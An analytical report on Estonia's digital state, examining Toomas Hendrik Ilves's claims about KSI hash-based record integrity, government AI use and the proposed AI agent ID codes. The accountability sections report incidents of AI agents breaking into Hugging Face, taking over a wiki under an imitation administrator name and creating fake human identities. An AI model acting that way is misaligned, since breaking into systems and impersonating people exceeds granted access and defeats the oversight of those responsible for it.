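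AI agents make privacy more important. Estonia limits what any one official can see by keeping its registers separate, but an agent that handles a whole problem has to combine data from several of them. Even the tree permit can involve sensitive information. The forest portal shows a logged-in landowner the exact boundaries of the eagle's habitat, and an agent with the same access would have to avoid revealing them to anyone else.

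### How linked hashes reveal a changed record

Estonia protects the integrity of records with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short value calculated from a record by a fixed rule, so changing the record almost certainly changes the hash. Linking the hashes makes each one depend on those before it.

Suppose a hospital stores each blood type as the patient's number followed by a digit, 1 for A, 2 for B or 4 for O. To calculate a hash, it multiplies the previous hash by 10, starting from 0, adds the new record, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. An intruder then changes patient 17 from type O to type A.

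| Patient and blood type | Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, type O | 174, changed to 171 | 77 | 74 |
| 18, type A | 181 | 78 | 48 |
| 19, type B | 192 | 2 | 90 |

The second original hash, for example, comes from 10 × 77 + 181 = 951, which leaves a remainder of 78 when divided by 97. The intruder changed only the first record, but all three hashes changed as a result. An intruder who controls the database could also replace the stored hashes, so the hospital must keep the last original hash, 2, where the intruder can't reach it. Anyone who recalculates the chain and gets 90 instead of 2 then knows that a record has changed.

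This rule is far too weak for real use. Replacing 174 with 271 would leave the first hash at 77, and nobody would notice. Real cryptographic hash functions make it practically impossible to find such a substitute.

The Estonian company Guardtime runs Keyless Signature Infrastructure (KSI), the system that the state uses. As Martinovic and colleagues describe it, an agency sends KSI the hash of a record and keeps the record itself. KSI builds a hash tree by combining the hashes from many users in pairs, then combining the results until a single top hash remains. Guardtime adds a new top hash to a permanent "calendar" every second. The agency receives a token that lets it recalculate the path from its record to the top hash. Guardtime periodically publishes a hash covering the whole calendar in a medium that is hard to alter, such as a widely read newspaper. An attacker who took over all of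 KSI's computers still could not change the printed copies.

The method reveals a change but does not prevent it, and the original value cannot be recovered from the hash. Martinovic and colleagues point out that the chance of detection depends on how often somebody checks. A weekly check would not help a patient who needs a transfusion the day after the change.

### The 2008 blockchain claim

Ilves says Estonia put all critical national data on a modified blockchain in 2008, but that date fits the launch of the technology better than its adoption by the state. The Blockchain, a trade website, reports that the technology, called KSI, has run continuously since April 2008. Selected government organisations began using it in 2011, according to a press statement quoted in Brave New Coin's *E-Estonia initiative progresses with blockchain partnerships*. A report by the consultancy PwC, quoted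 by ForkLog, dates the first production use to 2012, in the register of inheritances.

The official agency Invest in Estonia comes closest to supporting Ilves, saying that blockchain-based protection began in 2008 and has operated at scale since 2012. Priisalu and Ottis add that Estonia already used linked hashes, which they call a "rudimentary predecessor" of blockchain, before its Information System Authority introduced the newer technology. Martinovic and colleagues list eight state registers and systems that were adopting or using KSI by the end of 2017, including the health, property and business registers. Their study had Estonian government funding, so they are unlikely to have understated the number. Ilves is right that Estonia started early, but his claim about "all" critical data in 2008 is an exaggeration.

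The comparison with bitcoin is misleading, and the square brackets around it in the article mark it as the newspaper's addition. KSI was running before bitcoin started in 2009, so it cannot be a modified version of bitcoin. Both link hashes, but bitcoin lets strangers add to a shared ledger and requires them to do so much computation that the history is very hard to rewrite. In KSI, a group of known servers instead agrees on each new entry by majority, and the printed hashes protect the history.

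Some critics object to calling it a blockchain. Gerard (2017), in *Estonia's smartcard security problem is probably not blockchain-related*, argues that Guardtime redefined the word to mean a Merkle tree, or hash tree. The hashes reveal tampering whatever the system is called.

### Errors that the hashes cannot catch

A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since the agency registered it, but the record may have been wrong from the start. If a nurse with a valid login enters the wrong blood type, the hash will still match every time it is checked. Investigators can use a protected log to find out who made the entry, but only after somebody suspects a mistake.

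Felling permits provide real examples of problems that an integrity check would have missed. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Fellings and protection of natural values* (2025) describes permits that did not set the restrictions needed to protect a species or habitat. *Riik peab kaitsealuse liigi elupaiga leiust maaomanikke teavitama* (2023), a statement from Estonia's Supreme Court (Riigikohus), summarises a case in which the Environmental Board recorded a goshawk habitat in 2019 without telling the landowner, then refused to register the owner's felling notifications that arrived in 2020. The court stressed that landowners must be told of such entries.

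Likewise, if an AI agent overlooked the eagle's habitat and issued a permit, the hash would only prove that nobody had altered the permit since. Ilves also says that it is hard to bribe a computer. That is a good argument for the example he gave UkraineWorld in 2018, a police radar that records every speeding car. It is weaker for an AI system that reads an applicant's own account of a tree, because the applicant may find wording that gets a favourable answer. Felling a tree cannot be undone, so someone would need to check doubtful cases before the permit goes out.

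### What Estonian agencies use

Ilves gave a lecture called "Digital Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" in Tartu on 13 May 2025. The University of Tartu announced beforehand that the lecture would examine how digital governance was changing in response to AI, with Estonia's secure and simplified services as the example. In the announcement, the organisers called trust, transparency and resilience increasingly critical as AI gains influence.

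Two months later, Estonia's current president, Alar Karis, said that government institutions had introduced about 200 AI applications, including virtual assistants, flood detection and self-driving museum buses, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). Estonia had also set up a public register explaining how its administration uses algorithms. The total is a poor measure of how far AI has changed the work of government, since a bus and a chatbot each count as one application. None of his examples is an agent that takes a citizen's request through several offices.

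The State Electoral Office is more cautious still. Arizona State University's *Country Profile*, written in 2026 by Cecilia Hammar of the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, reports that the office's staff use Microsoft Copilot for notes and editing, and a commercial search tool to find relevant law when someone complains about an election. Legal experts write the final answer. The office does not use AI in voting and has no plans to. It is considering AI agents to sort enquiries, provided that people can still reach a human. Elections are unusually sensitive, so other agencies may go further. But the office's use of Copilot already fits Ilves's advice to apply technology made elsewhere.

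Folha de S.Paulo reports that Estonia has begun introducing AI agents but doesn't name a service that uses them, so the tree permit seems to be a goal rather than an existing service. The newspaper also reports that the World Bank, which Ilves advises, ranks Estonia among the top three countries in government AI, with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

### Savings and public support

Ilves's figures concern the digital state as a whole. He gave Folha de S.Paulo an estimate of savings worth 2% of gross domestic product a year, but no calculation. Invest in Estonia claims that the digital state saves 800 years of time annually. If these are full calendar years, they come to about 7 million hours, or some 3,900 working years of 1,800 hours. About 700,000 people work in Estonia, so the saving would be roughly 0.5% of their working time. Lower spending on paper, travel and offices would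 add to this, but the agency's figure does not confirm Ilves's 2%.

He also said that 81% of Estonians support the digital government system, while 37% support the governing coalition. The 81% figure is plausible, since Karis reported 83% satisfaction with public online services, although satisfaction is not the same as support. The comparison with the coalition is unfair because voters have to choose between parties, while supporters of every party can like the same tax website. Approval of today's services also does not show that people would accept an AI system refusing them a permit.

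## AI agents and accountability

An AI agent that can obtain a permit can also file a false declaration or enter a system it has no right to use, and somebody must then answer for what it did. Ilves raised this problem at a gathering of digital security leaders in Cancún, Mexico, in September 2026.

### The remarks in Cancún

Folha de S.Paulo published Ilves's remarks in Portuguese, partly as quotation and partly as paraphrase. In the reporter's paraphrase, his main claim is that the "irresponsabilidade" of AI agents is a harder technical problem than securing the trust needed to hold a whole election online. "Irresponsabilidade" can mean recklessness as well as a lack of accountability, but the second meaning fits better because Ilves goes on to speak of "prestação de contas", or accountability. The headline puts the first half of the claim in quotation marks and omits the comparison with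 elections. The reporter also paraphrases the remedy, a tool still in development that the Estonian government would use to identify each agent.

The article gives no reason for the comparison, but there is an obvious one. An online voter picks from a fixed list and signs the choice, so the software carries out a single decision that a person made. An agent chooses its own intermediate steps, and its owner may see only the result. Investigating an agent's mistake means establishing who sent it, what they allowed it to do and what it did. However, an election system has to confirm who voted while hiding how they voted, which a permit office does not have to do, so it is debatable which problem is harder.

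Ilves gave the example of a recent breach in which OpenAI's agents got out of control and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In the quoted part of his remarks, he says the identification tool is meant to make somebody accountable and to prevent such episodes.

He said the breach happened the previous month, which would be August. The newspaper links his words to its own August report that OpenAI had taken 11 days to detect an attack by its AI on other companies. The attack began at least 11 days before that report, so it may date from July or earlier.

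### How agent identification works

An AI assistant that files a tax return often has to act as the user, with the user's passwords and full access, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*. The tax office then cannot tell the person from the software. Agent identification gives each AI agent its own credential, so that others can trace its actions to it and to whoever is responsible for it.

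The fullest official description comes from the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the web page of a project with a budget of 1 million euros that runs from May 2026 to April 2028. Its principles include clear responsibility, limited permissions, traceability and revocable authority. Suppose that a shop owner wants an agent to prepare payments to suppliers. A system built on those principles could work like this:

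1. The owner registers the agent, which receives a code and a secret cryptographic key. The key lets the agent prove to a bank that the code belongs to it.
2. The register links the code to the owner, who becomes the named responsible party.
3. The owner sets a mandate. The agent may read invoices and prepare payments of up to 500 euros until the end of the year, but may not approve them.
4. The bank checks each request against the mandate. It rejects a payment of 600 euros and sends one of 400 euros to the owner to sign.
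5. The bank logs the request, the mandate it relied on and the outcome.
6. If something goes wrong, the owner revokes the mandate and the bank refuses any further requests. Revocation does not bring back money that has already gone out.

The third and fourth steps provide most of the protection. The Estonian Information System Authority distinguishes between retrieving information, performing an action, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. An agent allowed to retrieve information should not automatically be allowed to act on it, and a person may still have to sign even when the agent is authorized to carry out a task. The log in the fifth step is useful only if nobody can alter it undetected, so it needs the same data integrity as any other state record.

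Estonia already has some of the parts, including a service called Pääsuke that manages and checks who may represent whom in the services connected to it. The authority still has to decide how a permit office or register would verify an agent's mandate. It plans to test the whole sequence on one public service and has left the detailed architecture open until then.

### Estonia's agent code

The government announced its own plan on 17 June 2026, three months before Ilves spoke. An advisory board called Eesti.ai proposed "AI ID codes", and Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed them. In the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), Michal said it must be clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights". An owner could limit an agent to viewing data, for instance, or to drawing up a payment. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give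 AI agents their own ID numbers*, explains that the codes are meant to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity.

On 4 September, eleven days before the Folha article, the economy minister presented the idea to an international audience. Vahtras (2026), in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, called for closing an "accountability gap" and discussed what a registration framework could look like. In Cancún, Ilves was therefore describing current government policy, and the idea of identifying agents should not count as his own proposal.

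The plan became narrower in the autumn. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a draft law under which a person could register an "agent code" in a shared register, so the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The first version would have let people and companies register several agents. The later version lets only individuals register, with one agent each, which for now excludes the businesses mentioned in the title of the minister's article. The government would assess the results before going further.

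Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, also strongly criticized the draft. In 11 pages of comments, it called the proposal incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry approved it by the deadline, although the State Chancellery did approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that the agent would also have to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person does with an ID card. He warned that if people gave broad authority to agents with weaker protection, the whole system could become less secure.

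In the example of the shop owner's agent, the draft dealt mainly with the second step, the link to a responsible person, while Ansper's complaint was about the first. If a code has no secret key, anyone who learns it could attach it to another program.

Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents their own identities but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This is a more modest aim than the "digital identities for AI agents" the government had announced in June, or the tool Ilves described, which was to identify each agent. The central idea survived the criticism. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would amend the Public Information Act to introduce the code. Such a bill still has to pass parliament.

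### What identification would prevent

Identification is most useful where a service demands a credential before acting. A bank can turn away an agent that has no mandate, and if a registered agent files a false declaration, the tax office can look up whose agent it was. A narrow mandate also limits the damage when an agent misreads its instructions. The bank will block a 600-euro payment by the shop owner's agent, however the agent interprets an invoice.

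An agent with a credential can still prepare a payment of 400 euros to the wrong supplier, and the bank would see nothing unusual in the request. The credential doesn't affect how the agent interprets a task, which depends on how its developers trained it and on the instructions it receives. *Law-Following AI*, a law article, is about the separate problem of designing agents that obey the law.

The Hugging Face breach is a weak example for Ilves's second purpose, prevention. An agent code would probably not have stopped it, because a break-in bypasses the credential check. OpenAI also traced the attack to its own AI without a state register. That took 11 days, which shows a weakness in revocation, since an owner can withdraw a mandate only after noticing that something is wrong.

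Other incidents from 2026 support the same conclusion. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki in May and made some of their edits under a name imitating an administrator's. In a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents created fake human identities. Visitors to an open wiki don't need a state credential. To catch such agents, websites would have to make every visitor prove who or what they are, which would raise the same free-speech objection as verified identity for people.

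Identification could still prevent some breaches indirectly. A company that expects to pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to test them more carefully, and it is easier to make the company pay if its link to the agent is on record. This is the best argument for Ilves's position, but it depends on liability rules as well as a register. As ComplexDiscovery points out, the June announcement did not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

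A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for bad advice from its chatbot without relying on such rules, and no code was needed to establish that the chatbot was the airline's. Cases involving several parties are harder. The American retailer Target treats a purchase by an authorised agent as authorised by the customer, while American Express says it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. A code would identify the customer in either case, but it would not determine who bears the loss.

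In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach lists what must be in place before the law can deal with agents: ways to identify the responsible actor, trace the cause of the harm and establish who gave the agent authority, and, in financial or high-risk cases, money to pay for the damage. A complete version of the Estonian system would identify the responsible actor and show who gave the authority, and its log would help trace the cause. The government has not announced any measure that would secure money to pay for damage.

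It can also be unclear what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs*, another law article, points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models. Estonia's draft partly avoids this problem because its code leads to a person. If the shop owner ran twenty copies under one code, the bank would still know whom to call, but not which copy had made the mistake or whether the others would repeat it.

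### Two other Estonian views

Ilves assumed that the agents had got out of control. But Dan Bogdanov, who directs Cybernetica's information security institute, considers talk of AI breaking into servers by itself a smokescreen for more ordinary cyber and economic risks. ERR, the Estonian public broadcaster, reported this on 28 September in *Dan Bogdanov* (2026). According to the headline, such talk serves stock-market interests.

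Bogdanov has a point that a break-in does the same kind of harm whether a person or software carries it out, and the victim needs much the same defences. AI companies may also profit if investors believe that their products are powerful enough to be frightening. But a motive to exaggerate does not show that the incidents were invented or that a person directed them. Admitting to an 11-day delay in detection is bad publicity, and the AI Security Institute, which reported an incident of its own, is a government body and has no investors. Moody also dislikes the word "rogue", because it makes software sound human, but still considers the incidents worrying.

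The investor Taavet Hinrikus takes them more seriously. Daily Baltic's *Hinrikus says AI will reach every sector* (2026) reports an October interview in which he said that he shared concerns about the risks of AI, that accidents had already happened and that more were likely. He wants companies to pay as much attention to safety measures as to making AI more capable. Hinrikus owns shares in Anthropic, a leading AI developer, which gives him the kind of financial interest that Bogdanov distrusts. He also expects AI to enter every field and create new jobs, so he is unlikely to be an alarmist.

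Ilves agrees with Hinrikus that the accidents are real. But Hinrikus wants the companies that build AI to act before an agent reaches the public, while Ilves's remedy applies later, when the agent is already dealing with other people's systems. That remedy would be needed even if Bogdanov were right, because a criminal can misuse an agent that works as its makers intended.

### Statements on loss of control

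The comment about Hugging Face is the closest Ilves is known to have come to discussing loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and cannot readily be stopped. He was talking about one incident and a practical remedy. None of his documented remarks addresses alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) or the possibility that AI could cause human extinction.

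This absence of evidence should not be read as a rejection. Most of the interviews were about digital government or Russia, and he may have said more in Estonian. *Europe Tonight hosts former Estonian President Toomas Hendrik Ilves* (Euronews, 2026), a television interview broadcast on 18 November, could also contain relevant remarks. Euronews tagged it "AI", but its written description mentions only a summit, Europe and the future of the global order.

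His recorded remarks also do not show whether he signed any of the main open letters on AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction, or the 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A signature would be better evidence of his views than his silence on AI risk in an interview about public services.

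His position can't be inferred from support for agent identification either, since someone can want agents to carry credentials and still fear much worse harms than a false tax return. The board that proposed the Estonian codes, for example, includes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of that institute, who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction.
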